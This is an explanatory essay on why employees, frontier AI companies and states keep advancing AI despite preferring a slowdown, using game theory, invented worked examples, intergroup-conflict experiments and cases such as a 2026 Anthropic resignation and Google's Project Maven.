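# Multi-level coordination failure in AI development: how individuals, companies and states pass the problem of restraint upward

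## What is the argument?

Multi-level coordination failure in AI development is a pattern in which employees, companies and governments keep advancing AI, although many of them say they would prefer everyone to slow down. An engineer who resigns expects a colleague to take over the work, a company that delays a model expects a competitor to release one, and a government that restricts its own companies expects a foreign government to pull ahead. Each therefore looks to the next level up for a solution, but there is no level above governments.

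The companies in question are the few frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. They are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, or xAI. All have American owners. China has its own developers, including DeepSeek, and the London policy institute Chatham House describes the United States and China as the dominant powers in AI.

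The heads of these companies now make a large part of the argument themselves. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. By then, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had applied the term "prisoner's dilemma" to "any lab or country" that slows down alone.

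### The premises

Restraint here means giving up speed in AI development for the sake of safety. Defection means declining restraint when all would be better off if all showed it. The word comes from game theory and carries no moral verdict. With those two terms, the argument has five premises:

1. Whoever shows restraint bears its whole cost and receives only part of the benefit.
2. Restraint by one actor changes the total risk little, because rivals fill the gap.
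3. So each actor continues, and says that only the level above can act.
4. The level above stands in the same position toward its own rivals.
5. Above states there is no authority.

The conclusion is that development goes on at a speed which most of the people responsible for it would rather reduce.

| Level | Restraint | Defection | Who fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Refusing a project, or resigning | Staying and doing the work | A colleague or a new hire |
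| Company | Delaying or withholding a model | Training and releasing at full speed | A rival developer |
| State | Limiting its own companies by law | Leaving them free, or helping them go faster | A rival state and its companies |

Premise 1 is easiest to see in a company. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that every week of delay gives rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers. The company that delays bears the whole loss, but if its caution makes a disaster less likely, everybody gains, including the competitors who did not wait.

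Premise 2 depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the work that one person or company declines to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a rough measure of it on 30 November 2026, when he announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining a new model (pretraining is the first large stage of building one). He said that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (The Business Times, *'Beyond our control'*). By that estimate, a leading company that stopped for good would delay the arrival of its next model's abilities by a few months, until someone else developed them.

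Yet Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI: what safeguards they put in place, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, one company's conduct matters more than premise 2 allows. But the same view strengthens the practical conclusion that people draw from the premise, because it gives careful people a reason to stay. If they left, they might hand the work to someone less careful.

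Premise 3 has plenty of evidence as a description of what people say. Fortune (2026) reported in July that companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules for all of them at once, and the experts it cited said this was because no single company could credibly slow down alone. Employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that summer also addressed the US government.

The evidence for premise 4 is more mixed. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?*, found that Beijing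 had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow down. That would fit either leaders who feel trapped in a race or leaders who simply like the speed, and only the first would support the argument.

Premise 5 is the least controversial. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a famous article by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), starts from this premise, that no institution can make and enforce international law. States still sign treaties and often keep them, and the premise leaves open how much they can achieve without a world police force.

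### The terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The argument uses five terms from game theory and economics.

An externality is an effect of someone's choice on people who had no part in it. For example, when a household heats with wood, only that household gets the warmth, but the whole street breathes the smoke. According to Premise 1, restraint has an externality because it makes everyone safer, while only those who show restraint bear its disadvantages.

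A dominant strategy is an option that is best for a player whatever the others do. Wearing a seat belt, for example, is the better choice whether other drivers are careful or reckless.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. If everyone drives on the right, for example, no driver gains by switching to the left. A game can have more than one equilibrium (everyone driving on the left would work just as well), and an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

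The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Suppose two shops on the same street each decide whether to open on Sundays. A shop that opens wins customers from the other if the other is closed, and keeps its own customers if the other is open. So both shops open, roughly the same trade is spread over seven days, and both owners lose their day off.

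The same structure holds for any number of players. Suppose there are *n* companies, that restraint costs a company *c*, and that it brings a safety benefit *b* to each of the *n* companies, its own included. They face a prisoner's dilemma when

*b* < *c* < *nb*.

A company always loses by showing restraint, because *b* is smaller than *c*, but all the companies would gain if they all showed restraint, because *nb* is larger than *c*.

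A trust dilemma, or stag hunt, resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but each side does best by matching the other's choice. There are therefore two equilibria, a good one in which both show restraint and a bad one in which both defect. Two people with a car that won't start, for example, will each gladly push if the other does, but neither wants to push alone. Jervis takes the older name, stag hunt, from a story in Rousseau about hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but will go without if one of them runs off after a rabbit. A guarantee that the other side will hold back is enough to make restraint the best choice in a trust dilemma, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma each side would still do better by defecting.

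If premise 2 holds in its strongest form, a single holdout can fill the entire gap, so restraint by some companies achieves nothing while even one other continues. But once all the others have stopped, the last company decides by itself whether the dangerous system gets built, and the danger falls on that company too. It may still want the prize, but if it fears the danger more, the game is a trust dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues formally that the race is a trust dilemma once the players consider disaster likely enough and bad enough.

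### Where the idea comes from

The best-known illustration of the problem is the pasture open to all in Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Each herdsman keeps the full proceeds of every animal he adds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Premise 1 applies Hardin's reasoning to AI models instead of cattle.

The economist Mancur Olson had already made the point more generally in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not voluntarily work for a common goal unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. This contradicts the common assumption that a group will act on a shared interest just as a person would act on their own. By his argument, AI researchers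 could agree that the pace is too fast and still keep working.

But Olson made an exception for small groups. He wrote that they may well produce some voluntary action, though usually less than would be best for the group, and that their larger members tend to carry more than their share. There are thousands of AI employees, perhaps half a dozen frontier developers and two leading states. His theory therefore predicts the worst failure among individuals and a milder one among companies and states, whereas the usual argument treats states as the hopeless level.

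Later work softened the theory further. The political scientist Ostrom notes that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Her studies found communities that had managed their commons well, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists the conditions she identified: small groups, clear boundaries, the ability to monitor, and sanctions that increase gradually. AI companies are a small group, but it is much less clear whether anyone can monitor them.

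Jervis extended the problem to states, which supplies premises 4 and 5. In his security dilemma, many of the means a state uses to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong threatened every other country with a coast. The dilemma can arise even if no state wants a war. Jervis also gives an example of how planners can reason their way into a race. In a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, the author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and he recommended building. He left out the case in which neither built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

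*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of cooperation between states, and that theorists need better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority.

The application to AI is recent. A RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), traces it to a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied the theory of collective action to AI companies, but treated whether a race would lead to a collective action problem, and how bad it would be, as "open questions". It lists conditions that would make the problem worse, including distrust between companies, a large gap between the value of winning and the value of losing, and front-runners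 being close together. According to Amodei, the front-runners are now close together.

Abraham and colleagues come closest to the multi-level argument when they describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. But their model includes only two countries and assumes that countries guide what firms do, so it can show how states might get stuck in a race but not that a company's predicament produces a state's.

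### A short chain, and sometimes a circle

"Regress" is a convenient but loose word for the way each level's defection leaves the problem to the level above. In philosophy, a regress normally has no end, because each answer requires another. This sequence has only three levels, and it ends with states because they have nobody left to pass the problem to.

Governments can also pass the problem back down to companies. On 29 September 2026 the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". Two months later they were asking the government for legislation again, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, replied that Amodei's plan amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. If Anyone Builds It's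 *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) had said a year earlier that nearly everyone in power seemed to assume somebody else would solve the problem. The forum post *An easy coordination problem* puts the burden on four company heads who say that AI endangers humanity (Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei) and asks what prevents them from agreeing to pause together.

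Those who say restraint must come from above may not mean it. A company can easily ask for a law in general while opposing the specific bill under consideration. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made that accusation in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly complains that companies and security officials increasingly use talk of a race with China to resist regulation. Statements are therefore weak evidence for premise 3. A delay that costs a company money is better evidence that it means what it says, though it also counts against the claim that everyone simply continues.

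### Three claims in one

Someone who accepts the whole argument accepts three claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

One premise of the argument is that every level really is a dilemma. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all the conditions for one, including that defection is the dominant strategy, but his is a preliminary working paper and dominance is the point in dispute. Restraint might be in each state's own interest whatever its rivals do, which game theorists call harmony. Or the players might prefer a race to a joint halt, which is called deadlock. Amodei's position shows how hard it is to tell these situations apart from outside. He wants a slower pace, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduces. Someone in a dilemma could call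 a halt infeasible, but calling it undesirable means that he would not choose one even if he could have it.

A separate claim is that the levels form a nested dilemma, in which the members of a group face a dilemma with one another while the group itself faces one with other groups. If companies could not hold back individually but their government was free to bind them all, an ordinary national law would solve their problem, as a Sunday closing law solves the shopkeepers'. The levels are linked only if the government fails to legislate because it fears a foreign rival, but lobbying or disbelief in the danger could also keep it from legislating.

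The five premises do not establish the boldest claim, that no remedy can hold. The lack of a world authority means that nobody can impose restraint on states, but it does not show that states cannot keep an agreement. Jervis himself argued that cooperation becomes more likely when joint restraint brings larger gains, when a side that shows restraint alone loses less, when cheating brings smaller gains, or when each side has better grounds to expect restraint from the other. He added that a prisoner's dilemma can be analysed much like a stag hunt if the players expect it to repeat indefinitely, because defection is then no longer the only rational choice.

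## How does one level's choice create the next level's dilemma?

The same calculation applies to an employee, a company and a government. Each compares what restraint would cost with what it would save. The saving depends on how far the actor's own restraint lowers the chance of a disaster, and on how much the actor would lose in one, which is its stake. An actor that follows only its own interest continues when

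*C* > Δ*p* × *S*

Here *C* is the cost of restraint, Δ*p* is how much this one actor's restraint lowers the probability of disaster, and *S* is the actor's stake. The product on the right is the benefit *b* from the inequality *b* < *c* < *nb*.

All three quantities grow from one level to the next. A company that delays a model slows AI more than an engineer who resigns, but the delay costs far more and the company has more to lose. The formula doesn't specify which quantity grows fastest. If the benefit grows faster than the cost, then at some level an actor will find restraint worthwhile even if no one else joins, and the regress stops there. Anyone who claims that engineers, companies and states are all stuck therefore has to show it separately for each.

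### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the calculation works.

Suppose an engineer considers a disaster as bad as losing 1,000 years' pay. Leaving her job would cost her 3 years' pay. Colleagues would take over most of her work, so leaving would lower the risk of disaster by only 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. That reduction is worth 0.1 years' pay to her, so she stays.

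Her company has a stake of $1,000 billion. A pause would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, which is worth $10 billion to the company, but it would cost $100 billion, so the company continues too.

Her country has a stake of $100,000 billion, so each percentage point of risk is worth $1,000 billion to it. If one of two rival states shows restraint, the risk falls by 3 points; if both do, it falls by 7. Joint restraint costs each state $1,000 billion, because the benefits of AI arrive later. If only one state holds back, the other gains a lead, which is worth $5,000 billion to its holder and costs the restrained state $5,000 billion in all. Taking a race between both as zero, a state's payoffs in billions of dollars are:

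| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State shows restraint** | 7,000 − 1,000 = 6,000 | 3,000 − 5,000 = −2,000 |
| **State races** | 3,000 + 5,000 = 8,000 | 0 |

Racing is better in both columns, yet both states would rather have 6,000 each than nothing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. (It would be a trust dilemma if a lead were worth less than 3,000 to its holder but still cost the other side 5,000.)

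In the example, the incentive to continue weakens at each higher level. The engineer loses 30 times as much from restraint as she gains, and the company loses 10 times as much. A state facing a racing rival would lose 5,000 and gain 3,000, a ratio of less than two. Other figures could reverse this pattern, but there is reason to expect it, because a larger actor keeps more of the benefit of its own restraint and has fewer rivals that could do the work it gives up. Olson made his exception for small groups on similar grounds. If a state's own restraint always cut the risk by more than 6 points, the state would hold back whatever its rival did.

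An actor that continues is in a dilemma only if everyone would also prefer joint restraint. If 100 engineers left together and their effects simply added up, each would gain safety worth 10 years' pay at a cost of 3 years' pay, so the engineers face a dilemma. But if six companies paused together, each would gain safety worth only $60 billion at a cost of $100 billion. The companies would therefore rather race than stop together, which makes their situation a deadlock rather than a dilemma.

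The result for the companies changes if a joint pause costs each of them much less than pausing alone. That is plausible, because a company would keep most of its customers if its rivals also paused. If a joint pause cost each company $20 billion, each would be $40 billion better off. So whether companies face a dilemma depends largely on how much of the cost of a pause is business lost to competitors rather than business that nobody gets.

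### Counting only the added risk

The fall in risk, Δ*p*, is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate and the easiest to underestimate. Carl Shulman, who developed the 2016 race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, has used the model to explain why people who believe that AI is very dangerous may still keep adding to the risk. A competitor weighs the gain from winning against only the risk that its own haste adds, rather than the whole risk of AI. It takes the risk from its rivals as given, since a disaster they caused would kill its own people just as surely.

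The risk each actor adds becomes part of the risk that the others take as given. Suppose two companies each have $1,000 billion at stake and can take shortcuts that each add half a percentage point to the risk they both face. A shortcut costs the company that takes it $5 billion in expected losses but wins it $20 billion of business from the other, so each shortcut makes sense for the company taking it. If each company takes ten, the business they win from each other cancels out, but the risk rises by 10 points, which costs each of them $100 billion in expected losses.

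Shulman adds that differences of opinion make this worse. The people who worry least set a high baseline of risk, and the others compare their own risk with it. Leaders also tend to think their competitors more dangerous than themselves, which makes winning seem like a contribution to safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the ratchet. Players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done before, and players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This fits Shulman's account of how rivals respond to one another, although people playing an idealised game are not risking their lives or their companies.

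One objection is that the people who build AI already bear much of the danger, since a disaster would kill them too and make their companies worthless. Delay also harms people outside the industry. If AI speeds up medical research, for example, a pause makes patients wait longer for treatments. An actor that applies *C* > Δ*p* × *S* ignores both how its restraint would make other people safer and how it would harm them. If those two effects are about equal, self-interest leads to roughly the pace that would suit everyone, and the remaining disagreement is about how dangerous AI is.

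Shulman accepts part of this. He doubts that most AI companies or governments would want an indefinite ban even without competitors. But he thinks most company leaders who expect to build extremely powerful systems would want a year or two for safety testing as they got close, and that competition takes this time away from them. On that view the dilemma is real, but what the world loses is a limited delay at a critical moment.

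### How the levels affect one another

In the worked example, each level has its own figures, and the state's dilemma would be the same without the company's. The levels form a chain only if a choice at one level changes the figures at another. This can happen in at least three ways.

When people or companies that hold back are replaced, rivals at the next level up may see no restraint. If an engineer resigns and her company hires somebody else, the company works at almost the same pace as before, so its competitors have no slowdown to respond to. If one American company delays a model and another American company overtakes it, the Chinese government still faces an American industry moving at full speed, so it has no restraint to reciprocate, even if many people have made sacrifices.

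When one level leaves restraint to the next, it changes the problem the next level has to solve. An executive who says that only the government can act has, for now, a respectable reason to keep going. By the time the government considers a law, companies are developing AI at full speed, and the law has to slow all of them at once. That makes the decision a national one, and officials will ask how it would affect the country's position abroad. If some of the companies had already slowed down, the government would have had less to give up.

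Role-playing provides a little evidence of this pattern. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants act as governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. The people playing companies generally ended up racing one another, and they stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. American firms also tended to side with the United States and Chinese firms with China. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from the recollections of the game's three senior facilitators and participants may have played companies the way they imagined companies behave.

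The third connection runs downward. A government that fears falling behind can pay its companies to go faster, and a company with the same fear can pay its staff to do so. In the worked example, a state that values a lead at $5,000 billion could easily offer a company $100 billion if it does not pause. Pausing would then cost the company $200 billion instead of $100 billion. The company in turn could promise the engineer shares that she forfeits if she leaves, raising the cost of leaving from 3 years' pay to 6. The upper level's dilemma therefore makes restraint more expensive at the levels below, so the regress is partly self-reinforcing.

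Dasdan's example of pressure on staff is China's "996" working culture (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week), which some American start-ups have copied to match its intensity.

But governments can push companies toward restraint as well as speed. In Intelligence Rising, cooperation was hard to achieve and usually required a government to step in, for example by partnering with its companies or nationalising them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even then, trust was difficult to secure and deception was common.

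### Experiments on conflicts between teams

Psychologists and economists have studied nested dilemmas since long before today's AI companies existed. *Team Games as Models of Intergroup Conflicts* (1993) explains that a two-player game hides disagreements within each group by treating the group as a single person, while an ordinary game with many players allows for those disagreements but leaves out the conflict between groups. The psychologist Gary Bornstein and his colleagues built a research programme on games that include both, and Bornstein reviews it in *Intergroup Conflict* (2002).

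The best-known example is the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. In Weisel and Zultan's version, from *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, there are two teams of three, and each player starts with 140 units of money. A player may pay 50 to contribute to the team's effort. Each contribution gives 30 to every member of the contributor's team, including the contributor, and takes 30 from every member of the other team.

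A contributor gets back 30 of the 50 and so loses 20, whatever anyone else does. Each contribution gives the contributor's team a net gain of 40, so the team does best if all its members contribute, but the two teams combined lose 50. Everyone ends up with 90 if everybody contributes, compared with 140 if nobody does.

"Cooperation" is therefore ambiguous here. A player who contributes is a loyal teammate but an aggressor to the other side, so refusing to contribute helps keep the peace even though it lets the team down. Loyalty within a group can be defection at the level above. People who praise AI researchers for their dedication to their company, or companies for their service to the nation, may be praising behavior the wider world wants less of.

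In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation* (2000), Goren and Bornstein had 120 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem play 60 rounds of a game between two teams of three. In half of the 20 sessions, teammates could discuss each round beforehand, but the teams never talked to each other. Players contributed 63% of the time with discussion and 25% without it, a rate that fell as the game went on. Talking largely solved each team's internal problem of getting members to contribute, but it made the conflict between the teams worse.

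The sessions with discussion varied widely around this average, though. In four of the ten, both teams eventually stopped contributing and stayed at peace. In three they fought almost at full strength, and in the other three they stayed somewhere in between. Strict reciprocity distinguished the peaceful sessions. Only 4% of players in those sessions contributed after a round in which the other team had contributed nothing, but 86% did after even one contribution. In the competitive sessions, 87% contributed even when the other team had just stopped completely.

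A team that wanted peace successfully signaled this by going from three contributors to none in a single round. When a team dropped only one contributor, the other side mostly did not respond in kind. Goren and Bornstein suggest that a small drop looks like one member shirking, which invites attack, whereas a complete stop can only be a decision by the whole team. If states read each other similarly, Beijing would learn very little about what Washington was willing to do from a delay by one American company.

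Players in this game lose money by contributing, so selfishness slows the conflict down. Frontier AI developers, however, pay their engineers well to contribute. An engineer's private interest and her company's interest both favour carrying on, so selfishness doesn't hold her back the way it reduced contributions in the silent sessions. The game is therefore a better model of soldiers than of AI staff. It may fit companies within a country, since a company that shared its best research with domestic competitors would help the nation at its own expense.

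Competition with a rival group can make people work harder for their own, which matters for the pressure that states and companies put on the levels below them. In *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, Bornstein and Erev (1994) review three experiments that showed this effect, including one in a real-life setting, and conclude that the competition affected people's motivation as well as their payoffs. In an experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef from the same year, contributions were roughly twice as high with a rival team as without one.

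Weisel and Zultan could not reproduce that result with 444 participants in Germany. When they presented the payoffs as a comparison between two teams, 41.7% of participants contributed with a rival team and 38.3% without one, a difference that chance could explain. When they described how each contribution harmed or helped individual people, a rival team lowered the share who contributed from 41.7% to 22.2%. They argue that people rally when they see a threat to their group but look after themselves when they feel personally threatened. So politicians who describe AI as a race between nations may well get more effort out of companies and engineers, but the experiments do not show that this reliably happens.

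Other experiments give people a direct choice between helping their own group and helping everyone. In *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) put people in two teams of four and gave each person ten units to divide. Each unit was worth €1 to a player who kept it. A unit given to the team paid 50 cents to each of its four members, and a unit given to the collective paid 25 cents to each of all eight participants. About 65% of participants gave more to their team than to the collective, while 18 to 20% did the reverse. In the first two experiments, both kinds of giving created the same total value, but participants showed the same preference in a third experiment where giving to everyone would have created more.

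Some teams played a version in which each unit a player gave to their own team also cost every member of the other team 25 cents. This lowered average giving from 3.72 to 2.75 units in the first experiment and from 3.56 to 2.74 in the second. The drop came from players who had shown concern for others in an earlier test, while self-interested players gave about the same in both versions. This is fairly encouraging, because it means many people favour their own side without wanting to hurt anyone else. But the players could see exactly how much their giving cost the other team, whereas an AI engineer who adds a hundredth of a percentage point to a global risk can't see the resulting harm to others.

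How people categorize themselves also affects how much they contribute to each level. Wit and Kerr (2002), in *"Me Versus Just Us Versus Us All" Categorization and Cooperation*, studied six people who belonged to two subgroups within one collective. Drawing attention to the individual, the subgroup or the collective made participants care more about that level and contribute more to it. They gave least to the collective when they thought of themselves as two subgroups. They gave it more when they saw the members of a subgroup as individuals, or when they shared another category with people in the other subgroup. By analogy, American and Chinese researchers who also think of themselves as one scientific community might weigh the common danger more heavily, though Wit and Kerr's participants had much less at stake.

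### One large game or several nested ones?

A simpler approach is to put all the actors into a single game. Dasdan, in his working paper of December 2025, argues that five conditions are together necessary and sufficient for what he calls a structural tragedy:

1. There are several independent actors.
2. Each chooses between two options, and one of the options harms the others.
3. Defection pays each actor more, whatever the others do.
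4. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected.
5. Structural barriers make cooperation difficult to enforce.

He acknowledges that most of this is standard theory. He is the paper's only author, wrote it with the help of AI systems, and asks experts for criticism. The conditions are still a useful checklist because each can fail separately. In the worked example, the six companies that lose as much by pausing together as by pausing alone don't meet the fourth condition, and the version of the states' game that turns into a trust dilemma doesn't meet the third. He also scores how severe each condition is and uses the scores to rank AI against past cases such as arms control, but that ranking depends on the judgement that the conditions hold.

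One could defend the flat approach by applying the checklist three times, to engineers, companies and states. This works well enough for the first four conditions, but the fifth is harder to assess within one level because whether companies meet it depends on how willing their government is to bind them. If the government holds back because it fears a foreign rival, companies meet the fifth condition because of a game in which they are not players. The actors' independence is also doubtful, because companies depend on their governments for contracts, permits and protection.

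Goren and Bornstein point out that the nested game becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between two players if each group acts as one person, and an ordinary dilemma among the members of one group if the other group's behaviour is fixed. A study of two governments with firm control over their companies therefore loses little by ignoring the companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states racing to build superintelligence, leaves out the games among actors within each nation and names them as a possible extension. It also warns that extra complications can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable, which is a fair reason to start with a single-level model.

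The two approaches can give different advice, however, for example about mergers. Suppose the United States combined its frontier developers into one national laboratory. In a flat game this should help, because each player's restraint achieves more when there are fewer players. Merging five companies into one would leave fewer actors to coordinate and end the domestic race.

In a nested game, the merged laboratory is also a stronger competitor to China, because it pools researchers, computing power and ideas that the companies once kept from one another. If this raised the value of a lead from $5,000 billion to $7,000 billion in the worked example, racing against a restrained rival would pay $10,000 billion instead of $8,000 billion, and restraint alone would cost $4,000 billion instead of $2,000 billion. Joint restraint would still be worth $6,000 billion. Each state would therefore have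 more to gain from defecting and more to lose if it held back alone. In Intelligence Rising, races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc would use military action to stop the winner from deploying its system.

Yet a government with a single laboratory could also make a promise that its own companies would not undermine. The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain abroad and at home at once, and a merger would simplify the bargaining at home. The peaceful teams in Jerusalem had this advantage, as nobody voiced any fear in their discussions that a teammate would break ranks.

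## Why do people who fear AI keep building it?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a public statement that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he tried to explain why people who believe this keep building AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not grasped how much is at stake. He thought people at Anthropic have, but they expect nobody else to act responsibly and conclude that they must get there first.

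Colleagues who stayed did not dispute the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. So at least some of those who stay know the risk and have other reasons for staying.

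### The case for staying

An engineer who is worried about AI might reason as follows. If she leaves, she will give up a great deal of money and someone else will do her job. If she stays, she can argue for caution where the decisions are made. Her employer is also more careful than its rivals, so it is better for the world if her employer leads.

Money is the easiest motive to document. Anthropic staff must stay six months before their shares vest and become theirs to keep. Coxon left after four months (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). In November the company went public and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

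Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, though. When the political scientist Rob Reich asked him at Stanford why he kept them, he called them "blood money" and said "I like money, bro" (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*). A few days later he promised their whole value to AI safety organisations (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). If a man who had already resigned over the danger found it hard to give up his shares, shares must strongly influence people who have not resigned. But wealth can also make leaving easier, because someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to lose a salary.

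The first and third reasons are in tension. If an equally capable engineer would replace her, it is hard to see how she makes much difference by staying. She can hold both beliefs only if she thinks her replacement would be as skilled but less cautious. Her caution may matter if she decides which safety tests a model must pass. It is less likely to matter if her job is to make training run faster, since a more careful person would still make it run faster. Coxon's doubts fit this distinction. In November he said he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more effect by staying and moving to safety research, which had not been his job.

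Coxon had acted on the fourth reason himself. InfoCom reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but left because he no longer believed that any company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. Similar reasoning led to Anthropic's founding. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), Amodei and a group of like-minded colleagues left OpenAI in 2020. Their departure may have made the field more careful, but the company they founded became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

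### How replaceable is an AI researcher?

Replaceability is a matter of degree, and a rough formula shows what it depends on. Suppose it takes *d* months to fill a vacancy and the new person does a fraction *r* of what the old one did. Over a period of *T* months, the company loses

*d* + (1 − *r*)(*T* − *d*)

months of the old employee's work.

In a hypothetical example, an ordinary engineer leaves a company and is replaced after 3 months by someone 95% as productive. Over the two years after the engineer leaves, the company loses about 4 months of work. If a leading researcher leaves instead, and the replacement takes a year to find and is half as productive, the company loses 18 months of work.

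The pay of top researchers suggests that companies consider some of them close to irreplaceable. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the most sought-after have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But few people can command such sums, and OpenAI has about 10,000 employees on LinkedIn. A typical new hire is probably right to believe that somebody else would otherwise do the job.

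The formula also leaves out where the successor comes from. If OpenAI fills a vacancy with someone from Google, Google has a vacancy. The chain ends only when a company hires someone from outside frontier AI or leaves a post empty. For very rare skills there may be nobody outside to hire, so a departure that barely affects OpenAI can still leave the industry with one fewer researcher. This assumes that the person leaves frontier AI altogether, because a researcher who moves to a competitor takes those skills along.

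The effect of one departure also depends on how many other people leave. One engineer can leave without anyone noticing, but if 200 with the same specialism left in a month, the company would run out of suitable candidates long before it had replaced them all. So "my leaving would change nothing" may be true of each engineer even though it is false of the group.

### Is "someone else would do it" an excuse?

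Even where the claim is true, it doesn't settle what a person may do. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who opposes chemical weapons but badly needs work. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, it will hire a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Judged only by its results, taking the job looks right. Williams objected that it also matters that George would be the one making the weapons. People readily accept this in simpler cases, such as that of a getaway driver, who is still guilty even if the gang had a second driver waiting.

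In 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered harms made up of contributions too small to notice. He imagined a hundred bandits who come upon a hundred villagers at lunch and each take one bean from every bowl. No villager can detect what any one bandit took, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, however small. By the same reasoning, an AI engineer is responsible for her share of the risk even if nobody could detect it.

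Building AI is arguably unlike robbing villagers, because the engineer expects it to cure diseases as well as create danger. If the work is acceptable when done carefully, it matters who would replace her, and refusing could make things worse for everyone else. But another person's willingness to do the work doesn't make it right if it is wrong in itself. Much of the disagreement between those who resign and those who stay is about which of these is true. An engineer's judgment that she is replaceable is also suspect, because she is usually the one who would lose shares by resigning.

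### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is the best test of what happens when employees refuse together. The US Defense Department set it up in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google was one of its contractors. When Google's part became widely known in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned.

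In June 2018, after employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. A week later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons. Only about 5% of the workforce had signed the petition. That was enough partly because the contract was worth little to Google compared with its researchers' goodwill.

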